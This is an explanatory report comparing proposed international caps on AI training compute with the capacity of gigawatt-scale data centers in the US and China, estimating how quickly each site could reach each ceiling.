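# Training-compute ceilings above today's frontier and the gigawatt AI clusters already being paid for

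## What a headroom cap is and what counts as a financed cluster

Companies build their most capable AI models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips, a process called training. The size of that calculation is one of the few things outsiders can quantify about a new model. Several researchers and campaign groups have therefore proposed international agreements that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, a limit called a compute cap or ceiling. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made a cap the main provision of an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They wanted member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

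A headroom cap is a ceiling on training compute set above the largest training run so far. It requires almost nothing of developers when the agreement is signed, whereas a ceiling below that run would make them stop doing something on the day the agreement takes effect. A headroom cap restricts developers only when one of them wants to train a model with more compute than the limit allows. That may happen soon, because companies are building data center campuses whose chips and cooling draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about what a large nuclear reactor supplies, and they have already committed much of the money.

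### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to make one model. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Grok 4's training run, the largest on the public record, is estimated to have used about 5×10^26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Nvidia's H100, the chip the field uses as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. People often confuse FLOP/s with FLOP, and in a treaty the confusion would be serious. A cap in FLOP limits the total computation used to make a model, so even a slow cluster can exceed it by running long enough. A cap in FLOP/s limits how fast hardware may run.

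No cluster runs at its peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumed 50% when they estimated training costs. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used 60% and labelled the figure "anecdata". The compute of a run is then a single multiplication:

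training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A hundred thousand H100s at 50% utilisation for ten million seconds (about 116 days) come to 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 10^7 = 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. Clark started from a run of 10^26 FLOP and calculated that it would take about 150 million hours on the A100, the H100's predecessor, or $119 million at 80 cents an hour. He advised multiplying such costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but operations in both formats count the same towards a plain FLOP total, so a developer who switches to 8-bit could reach a ceiling in half the time.

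Clusters contain many kinds of chips, so analysts measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a 10-megawatt facility at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about a kilowatt each.

Running a trained model is called inference. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every word fragment processed, and inference takes two. The same chips can do both jobs, so a building full of them is useful to its owner even if a treaty rules out the largest training runs.

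*International Agreements on AI Safety* records disagreement about whether a threshold should count only pre-training, the long first phase on general data, or also post-training, the later refinement, and the computation spent in use. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate ban in the Scher proposal on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's much broader definitions, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, include data preparation and fine-tuning in a model's training compute. If a developer distilled the model from a larger one, meaning trained it on the larger model's output, the larger model's training counts too. Trial models that people looked at and threw away do not count. Two treaties with different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same model exceeds 10^27 FLOP.

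### The largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after xAI released the model. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it really is the largest. Developers now seldom publish their training compute, so Epoch has to infer it from limited evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4×10^25 FLOP to train, with a range from 1.1×10^25 to 10^26, based on a hint that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 FLOP, as speculative.

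The trend suggests that the true frontier is higher than the largest recorded training run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolated to around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A developer that kept pace with the trend from Grok 4 onward would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025.

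A developer may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, or the companies may have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leading developers putting a lot of their computing into experiments that test training recipes before they commit to one long run. It also points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which gave rivals little reason to copy its size. Both explanations are plausible, and there is not enough public data to choose between them. The largest run as of December 2026 used at least 5×10^26 FLOP, if Epoch's estimate is right, and could have used several times that.

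### The ceilings on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical thresholds in four of them. They distinguish strict thresholds from regulated ones. Only strict thresholds are ceilings, because the agreement prohibits the activity above them. Above a regulated threshold, a developer must get a licence or accept monitoring.

The lowest cap is 10^24 FLOP, proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft would also require monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and of any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025). Openly available models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, already exceeded the cap when they wrote the draft.

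The next figure, 10^25 FLOP, is less well supported than the comparison suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit and attribute it to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper argues for preventing runs above some critical threshold, but it mentions 10^25 only as an example of an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals. It says that crossing the ceiling would bring "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like review than a ban. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group may well have meant the stricter reading.

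Two proposals, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's, allow training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP. Each also limits speed, and the effect depends heavily on what that limit applies to. Koopmanschap and Barten give the limit in *A Narrow Path* as 10^19 FLOP/s but don't specify whether it applies to a model, a training run or a whole site. Ten thousand H100s reach that speed at their peak. If the limit applied to sites, it would ban a gigawatt cluster, which is about a hundred times faster, and the 10^27 ceiling on training would hardly matter. If it applied to a single running model, the cluster could stay open and run many copies.

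Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is clearer. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* applies it to the rate of computation behind an AI model's outputs, not to a training run or a building, and gives the purpose as limiting how much inference one system of connected networks can perform. The scope is somewhat ambiguous because the appendix approximates the rate for a steadily running model by the speed of the whole cluster that serves it. But the underlying definition counts only computation that could have changed a given output, and separate customers' conversations do not affect one another. On that reading, a very large site could serve the public without coming near the limit. Keep the Future Human sets a different threshold for clusters, 10^18 FLOP/s, above which the hardware needs stricter verification and regular permission to keep computing.

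His 10^27 FLOP cap also covers more than a normal training cap. In the main text, it applies to all the computation that goes into any output, including inference. A system that ran at the full 10^20 FLOP/s and kept building on its own results would reach the cap in about 116 days, even if training it had used no compute.

The figure of 10^20 FLOP/s can cause confusion because the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used it. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the order applied the figure to single data centers with fast internal networks. The order required data centers above this threshold to be reported but did not prohibit them.

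| Proposal | Ceiling on training | Against the largest known run | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times lower | None; large groups of chips only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, possibly only a trigger for scrutiny | 50 times lower | 10^20 FLOP/s, an example for clusters |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 2 times higher | 10^19 FLOP/s, object unclear |
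| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10^27 FLOP, inference included | 2 times higher | 10^20 FLOP/s, for one system's outputs |

Only two of the published ceilings, both at 10^27, are above the known frontier. They exceed it by a factor of two, which is about five months of growth on Epoch's trend. If an undisclosed run has already passed 10^27, none of the published ceilings is a headroom cap.

### Five stages of commitment

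A gigawatt campus starts as an announcement in which a company or government names a site and a size. It counts as contracted once the parties have signed binding agreements, such as a lease or an order for chips. It counts as financed once lenders, bond buyers or the owner have committed the money to build it.

Construction and operation are easier for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from local permits or the first land clearing visible in satellite images, and the start of operation from the first sign of live electrical load. By default it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first power, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It separately records when total campus power reaches one gigawatt, which can happen well before the campus is complete. These dates don't show who has paid, so finding that out requires company filings and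 loan documents.

The order can vary, since a company with plenty of cash may clear land before it arranges any borrowing. A single campus is also often in several stages at once, with one building drawing power while another has only been announced. A headline total in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to what a cap would conflict with. The relevant figure is the capacity at each campus that somebody has already committed the money for.

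Changing course becomes much more expensive at each stage. A company that cancels an announced site suffers some embarrassment and perhaps a lower share price. A tenant with a signed lease generally owes the rent even if its chips are switched off, and a company that has issued a bond must repay it with interest whatever a treaty permits. The amounts are large. Epoch AI estimates that one 1.1-gigawatt campus, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has a capital cost of $35 billion. Outside money is also becoming more important. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

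A company can in principle limit its exposure by growing in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes tenfold increments, each of which gives the investor a chance to decide whether to continue. But it also notes that lead times are getting longer. A developer may then have to sign for the next site before it has seen what the last one could do, and it would already have committed the money if a ceiling were imposed in between.

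The company that a cap stops may also not be the one that owes the debt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their computing. The loss from an unusable cluster could therefore fall on the developer, its landlord or the landlord's lenders, depending on the lease's terms on changes in the law.

### When a ceiling binds

A ceiling binds a developer if it stops a training run that the developer would otherwise carry out. A company with enough chips for a run of 10^28 FLOP might prefer to use them for experiments, a few mid-sized models and inference for customers. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would then not affect the company, but it would bind if the company had planned a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

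Even then, the owner can use the chips that would have trained the forbidden model to train several permitted ones or answer customers' requests. The owner loses the difference in value between the planned run and the next best use, which could be small or ruinous. If the chips sat idle, the owner would lose the full value of the planned run.

Some rules would leave data halls unused. A limit on the computing speed of a whole site would do so directly. The verification rules in the Scher proposal might also have this effect. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe them, the operator must power off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. A cluster could fall under that rule without ever attempting a run above the ceiling.

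Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving even under a compute ceiling lower than what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms improve too. He also assumes the parties will raise the ceiling in steps, and notes that raising it far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. If governments raised a headroom cap every time a new cluster was about to reach it, the cap would never bind anyone, even though the treaty stayed in force.

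## How fast a gigawatt cluster would reach the proposed ceilings

By the end of November 2026, three American campuses each had enough equipment to draw at least a gigawatt: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the first Stargate site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates their IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone, at 1,246, 1,037 and 824 megawatts respectively. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50%, and bring Abilene to about 1.2 gigawatts.

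These are outside estimates based on satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI warns that its cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, although it was off by a factor of 1.5 or less wherever Epoch had another figure to compare. A capacity of "1,019,000 H100-equivalents" is therefore only approximate.

### The sites and their dates

The table gives computing capacity in millions of H100-equivalents. The future dates are Epoch AI's projections, and most have changed at least once.

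| Site | Users | April 2026 | Latest | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 0.56 | 1.48 | 1.82, February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 0.25 | 1.02 | Complete |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.75, March 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.39 | 0.77 | Complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.53, May 2028 |
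| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 4.14, January 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 3.62, November 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 5.10, December 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2.88, December 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2.63, December 2028 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2.50, December 2028 |

Stargate is a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, with seven sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, put the sites' planned capacity at over 9 gigawatts and 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much AI computing as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. The 20 million figure is rounded up generously, since the April estimates for the individual sites total about 18 million. The newer estimates in the table also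 total about 18 million after adding up to 300,000 for Lordstown, a small seventh site in Ohio.

Abilene has changed most since April, when Epoch AI thought four of the eight buildings were running. It later changed the start date for two of them to late May, because Oracle had announced on 22 April that 200 megawatts were in operation, the capacity of only two buildings. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes, based on the pace of construction, that they were running by 1 November.

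No other Stargate site was running at the latest update. In June, Epoch AI expected the first building at Shackelford to start on January 1, 2027. By July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* had moved the date to August 2027, because the newer estimate allows six months between the end of construction and full operation. The site's projected capacity has also fallen since April, from 4.2 to 3.6 million, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* raised its estimate from 4.6 to 5.1 million. *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* all give December 31, 2028, based on admittedly rough reasoning. For Milam, Epoch AI took the usual two to two and a half years from land clearing and added a year because delays are more likely than early finishes.

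Colossus 2 grew faster than anything else on the list. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the millionth H100-equivalent to June 2026. Its owner, SpaceXAI, shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, so a single training run may never use all of it. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that two more buildings opened at New Carlisle in October and that the next fourteen should follow in 2028.

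Microsoft's Wisconsin campus shows how much a plan can change after construction starts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts in four buildings by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the site with eleven buildings, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now expects 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in May 2028. Including cooling, the total is roughly the same as in the earlier projection, but about half a year later. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that the sister site doubled in June and is complete.

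Hyperion has the widest gap between announced capacity and construction. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, Meta is expanding the campus to 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1.6 gigawatts at the start of 2028 and finds no concrete evidence yet that this site alone will reach 5 gigawatts.

Sites with the same power capacity can also differ widely in computing speed. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Abilene has about 1,240, and the New Mexico site should have about 2,900 because its chips will be newer. A gigawatt site finished in 2028 could therefore reach a ceiling more than twice as fast as one finished in 2026.

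### The Chinese sites

The largest Chinese sites are about a tenth the size of the largest American ones. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 123,000 now, and Epoch AI projects 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027 (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). Huawei's flagship site at Horinger, in the same region, has 81,000, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*). *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at roughly 7% of the size of Colossus 2, which has grown since.

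The gap comes from the chips rather than the electricity supply. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, well under half of what Abilene gets, because US export controls keep Huawei behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's total computing output will be about a hundred times Huawei's.

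The Chinese developer DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt data centre at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports a first order of at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's figures for a Horinger building that will use the same chip imply that each is equivalent to about half an H100, so the order would equal about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference and has no current plan to train on them.

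Regional totals support the same conclusion. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 363,000 H100s, a quarter of Colossus 2. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a Chinese developer could in principle rent a larger cluster abroad than it could find at home.

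### From chips to run size

The formula from the previous section (chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds) gives the size of the run that each site could host. Take a site with one million H100-equivalents, close to what Abilene has now, at 10^15 FLOP/s each with 16-bit numbers. Assume a utilisation of 40%, a little below the figures that Scher and colleagues and Clark used. The site then performs

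10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^20 FLOP every second.

Dividing a ceiling by this speed gives the time the site needs to reach it:

- 10^24 FLOP takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.
- 10^25 FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.
- 10^27 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site performs about 3.5×10^27 FLOP. It could repeat Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 in about two weeks.

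An independent calculation by Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, agrees fairly well. Lee found that Fairwater Atlanta, which then had about 388,000 H100-equivalents, could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP equals about 50 such runs. For 388,000 H100-equivalents, the formula gives 4×10^26 FLOP in 30 days, or 20 runs, and a utilisation of 46% would give 23. Lee also expected the Wisconsin site to manage over 225 runs a month when finished, and the formula gives about 235 for its current projected size.

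The result for 10^27 moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed, for one million H100-equivalents | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Run size in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | 3.5×10^27 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 58 days | 1.7×10^27 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 19 days | 5.2×10^27 |
| 8-bit numbers | 14 days | 6.9×10^27 |
| Chips out of action 30% of the time | 41 days | 2.4×10^27 |
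| Half as many chips as estimated | 58 days | 1.7×10^27 |

The 30% figure is a guess based on Epoch AI's observation that data centers' average power draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If low utilisation, idle chips and an overestimated chip count are combined, the site needs 165 days to reach 10^27, but it still passes 10^24 in four hours and 10^25 in under two days. No plausible correction would make the two lower ceilings slow to reach, but the details matter for 10^27 because it is close to the capacity of one site.

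Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. Newer chips may lose more of that speed at 16 bits than the H100 does, since manufacturers have been designing for shorter number formats. The 16-bit times for sites that open in 2028 could therefore be too short.

With the same 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, Colossus 2 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days if one user had all of it. New Carlisle would take 35 days and Fairwater Atlanta 38. Microsoft's one open building in Wisconsin would need 65 days, and the finished campus less than a week. Zhangbei would need over seven months and Horinger almost a year. Once expanded as planned, the VNET site could do it in 75 days.

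### How long a run can last

A cap in FLOP doesn't limit how long a training run can last, but developers don't train one model for years, because a long run ties them to the chips and training methods they had at the start. Training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days.

A simple model shows roughly where patience stops paying. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date and can use only the hardware that exists when the run begins. Starting earlier gives more time on a smaller cluster. If the largest available site grows at a rate g, a run of length T has a size proportional to

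T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. That makes g equal to 0.693 divided by 7, or about 0.1 a month, and the best length comes out at about ten months. A site with one million H100-equivalents would perform about 10^28 FLOP in that time.

The model leaves out better training methods, which favour a later start and so a shorter run. But a developer who can add chips partway through has less reason to wait. A 100-day run that finishes on the same date as the ten-month run still does nearly two thirds as much computation, and its developer can wait almost seven months longer before deciding what to train. That makes 100 days a sensible length for comparing sites, with ten months as a loose upper limit.

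### Linking several sites

A ceiling on training compute applies to a model, so a developer that splits a run among several campuses has to count the compute used at all of them. Whether splitting a run is practical depends mainly on the connections between the campuses. Each campus usually trains its own copy of the model on different data. The campuses then exchange the corrections they have calculated, and every copy applies the same combined correction before the next step.

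For example, if a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, each exchange involves sending two terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries ten trillion bits a second. If each site processes a hundred million word fragments per step, a million H100-equivalents would finish the calculation in about 1.5 seconds, so the chips could spend about half their time waiting. The developer can buy faster links, overlap sending with calculation, or let each site take several steps between exchanges, though exchanging less often can make the model learn less from the same amount of computation.

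Companies are already building for training across multiple sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. Epoch AI lists both Fairwater campuses under a single project, "Microsoft AI WAN", and WAN normally stands for wide-area network. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described Amazon's Project Rainier as one cluster spread across three states, with Claude running on a million of its chips. Neither the listing nor the article proves that Microsoft or Anthropic has trained one model across all of these sites. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* says training may become geographically distributed because it is hard to deliver enough power to a single place.

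The two Fairwater campuses together have 1.2 million H100-equivalents and could perform 4.2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. After the Wisconsin expansion, they could perform 1.8×10^28 FLOP in the same time. Project Rainier is about as large today as the Fairwater pair if it consists of New Carlisle and the two Mississippi campuses described in Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*. Epoch AI considers both Mississippi campuses likely parts of the project but labels Anthropic's use of them speculative. Anthropic also rents all 276,000 H100-equivalents at an older site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

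All seven Stargate sites together, at about 20 million H100-equivalents, would reach 10^27 FLOP in 35 hours and perform about 7×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The site-by-site total of 18 million gives 6.2×10^28. Both totals are upper bounds on the sites' combined output, since the sites are spread from New Mexico to Michigan and most of them don't exist yet. In 2024 Belfield thought a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. With 18 million H100-equivalents, the pooled sites would need about ten and a half months for that, slightly longer than the optimal length in the simple model above.

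### The limits on speed

Speed limits such as the 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and the 10^20 in Aguirre's plan normally refer to peak speed, so utilisation doesn't affect the comparison. One million H100-equivalents peak at 10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 100 times the lower limit and 10 times the higher. Colossus 2 peaks at about 150 times the lower limit and 15 times the higher, and at twice that with 8-bit numbers. The New Mexico site's projected 8-bit speed is 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousand times the lower limit.

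If the limits applied to whole sites, they would rule out much smaller buildings too. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 80 megawatts of IT power at Abilene's efficiency, or 34 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI expects in New Mexico. Whether a site complies could also depend on the number format used in the definition. Horinger runs at 1.6×10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit ones, so it would exceed a limit of 10^20 only if the limit counted 8-bit operations.

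If a speed limit applies to a single training run, a run held to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would restrict it before the total-compute ceiling did. A gigawatt site could comply with Aguirre's limit on the narrower reading, which counts only one system's outputs.

### Whether anyone would use a site this way

All of this concerns what a site could do, and there is little public information about the runs that developers actually plan.

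Some evidence suggests very large runs are coming. The Louisiana announcement calls Hyperion Meta's largest AI training cluster, and Epoch AI thinks both Fairwater sites probably provide training compute for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calculated that, if the growth of training runs continued, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Running these for 100 days at 40% utilisation would provide 8.6×10^27 FLOP. The projection is an extrapolation and doesn't show that anyone has scheduled such a run.

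However, Fairwater Atlanta could have reached 10^27 in 75 days with the buildings it had in October 2025. Almost a year later, the largest known run was still Grok 4, which was smaller than that. A secret run or better uses for the chips could explain this.

Knowing how companies divide their compute would help settle this, but the public figures are few and old. Google measured its energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots became popular, and found that about three fifths went to inference and two fifths to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research and development money probably went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released models. The Google figures are for energy and the OpenAI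 figures are for money, both of which correspond only loosely to FLOP.

How much training a ceiling allows also depends on whether it counts reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch that this stage had used roughly as much compute as pre-training. If that is typical, a ceiling that counts only pre-training would allow about twice as much total training compute as one that counts both.

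Belfield wrote in 2024 that a frontier run takes months and uses a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. The company could still use most of its annual compute for other work, for example if it devoted half its chips to one model for three months.

A small share of a company's compute can now be enough to reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling. Abilene and the two Fairwater campuses together have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI could use all three, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 13% of their capacity for 100 days, or 3.5% for a year. Putting a tenth of a year's compute into one model would bring it to 2.8×10^27 FLOP. The ceiling therefore still matters even when experiments and customers use the great majority of a company's chips.

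It is also easy to fill a site without breaking the ceiling. Here is an invented schedule for 100 days on one million H100-equivalents, which have about 3.5×10^27 FLOP to spend:

- One new model takes 5×10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 4×10^26 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9×10^26.
- Two hundred experiments at 3×10^24 each take another 6×10^26.
- Inference takes the remaining 2×10^27 or so.

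The last item is enough compute for a model of 100 billion parameters to produce about 100 trillion word fragments a day, at two FLOP per parameter for each fragment. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation in inference than in training, so the real output would be smaller. Nothing on this schedule exceeds 10^27 FLOP, and no chip has to stand idle. The owner could instead train three models of exactly 10^27 FLOP, one after another, in 87 days.

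The same schedule would be illegal under the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The main model would use about 900 times the permitted compute, and each experiment about three times. The cluster's owner could still sell inference on existing models, subject to monitoring, but would have to abandon most training near the present scale.

### Which ceilings would bind

The percentages below are the share of a cluster's computing that one 100-day run would need to reach each ceiling, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. A ceiling constrains a developer who wants to give one run a larger share. For limits on whole sites, the table shows how far peak speed exceeds the limit. The pooled column assumes the Stargate sites are finished and linked, and adds their speeds together for the site limits.

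| Limit | One gigawatt site (1 million H100-equivalents) | One company's pooled sites (Stargate, 18 million) | Largest Chinese site today (130,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Binds above 0.03% | Binds above 0.002% | Binds above 0.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | Binds above 0.3% | Binds above 0.02% | Binds above 2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Binds above 29% | Binds above 1.6% | Does not bind; the whole site manages 4.5×10^26 |
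| 10^19 FLOP/s, if applied to sites | Exceeded 100 times over | Exceeded 1,800 times over | Exceeded 13 times over |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, if applied to sites | Exceeded 10 times over | Exceeded 180 times over | Exceeded 1.3 times over |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, for one system's outputs | Does not bind the site as a whole | Does not bind the pool as a whole | Does not bind the site as a whole |

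## The case for a ceiling above the frontier and the case for one below it

Published proposals set ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, for different purposes. Anthony Aguirre would leave most of the dangerous models to licensing and liability law and keep the ceiling as a last barrier against superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Scher and colleagues would combine their ceiling with a ban on some research to keep new models weaker than the best existing ones.

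### 10^27 as a last barrier

Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 FLOP in one footnote of his 2025 chapter for Keep the Future Human. He notes that this is more compute than any system so far has been trained with, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute could justify a larger or smaller figure. He doesn't mention sparing data centers as a reason. He calls the plan minimally invasive because only a few major companies would face requirements, but that would be just as true of a ceiling at 10^26 FLOP.

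He thinks the cap can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. But he writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unless it is quite low". By AGI he means AI that combines high capability, autonomy and generality. Preventing its dangerous forms therefore depends in large part on the licensing and liability rules that apply below the ceiling.

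Aguirre's appendices, which begin with *Compute accounting technical details*, sort AI systems into five tiers:

- Systems that are weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence face no requirements.
- A system that is strong in one of these may need a safety case before release, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow and would belong here.
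- If a system is strong in two, the developer must register it before training and pass independent audits before release.
- If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts. Release then requires, among other things, a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- Any model above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP/s of inference is prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap.

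The fourth tier has no compute threshold. The leading models of late 2026, which companies sell as agents for long tasks, would probably count as strong in all three properties. A developer could then need permission for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP or far less, so the owner of a gigawatt cluster might clash with a regulator long before reaching the ceiling.

Aguirre would add to the pressure through liability law. Anyone who built or ran a system that was strong in all three would by default be liable for any harm it caused, even without being at fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its model used less than a set amount of compute, which Aguirre puts at most at a tenth of the cap. Grok 4 used about half the cap, so it wouldn't qualify. He hopes companies will respond by not building full AGI until they can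 make it trustworthy.

Andrea Miotti, the other main proposer of 10^27, first proposed a much lower ceiling. The 2023 text of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. OpenAI had used about 20 times that limit to train GPT-4, which it released earlier that year. The treaty would have required states to prohibit developing, possessing or using such a model.

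The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is a thousand times higher, although the plan still aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten report the number but give no reason for it. They also list a licensing regime that starts at 10^25 FLOP, which may serve some of the purpose that the ban had in 2023.

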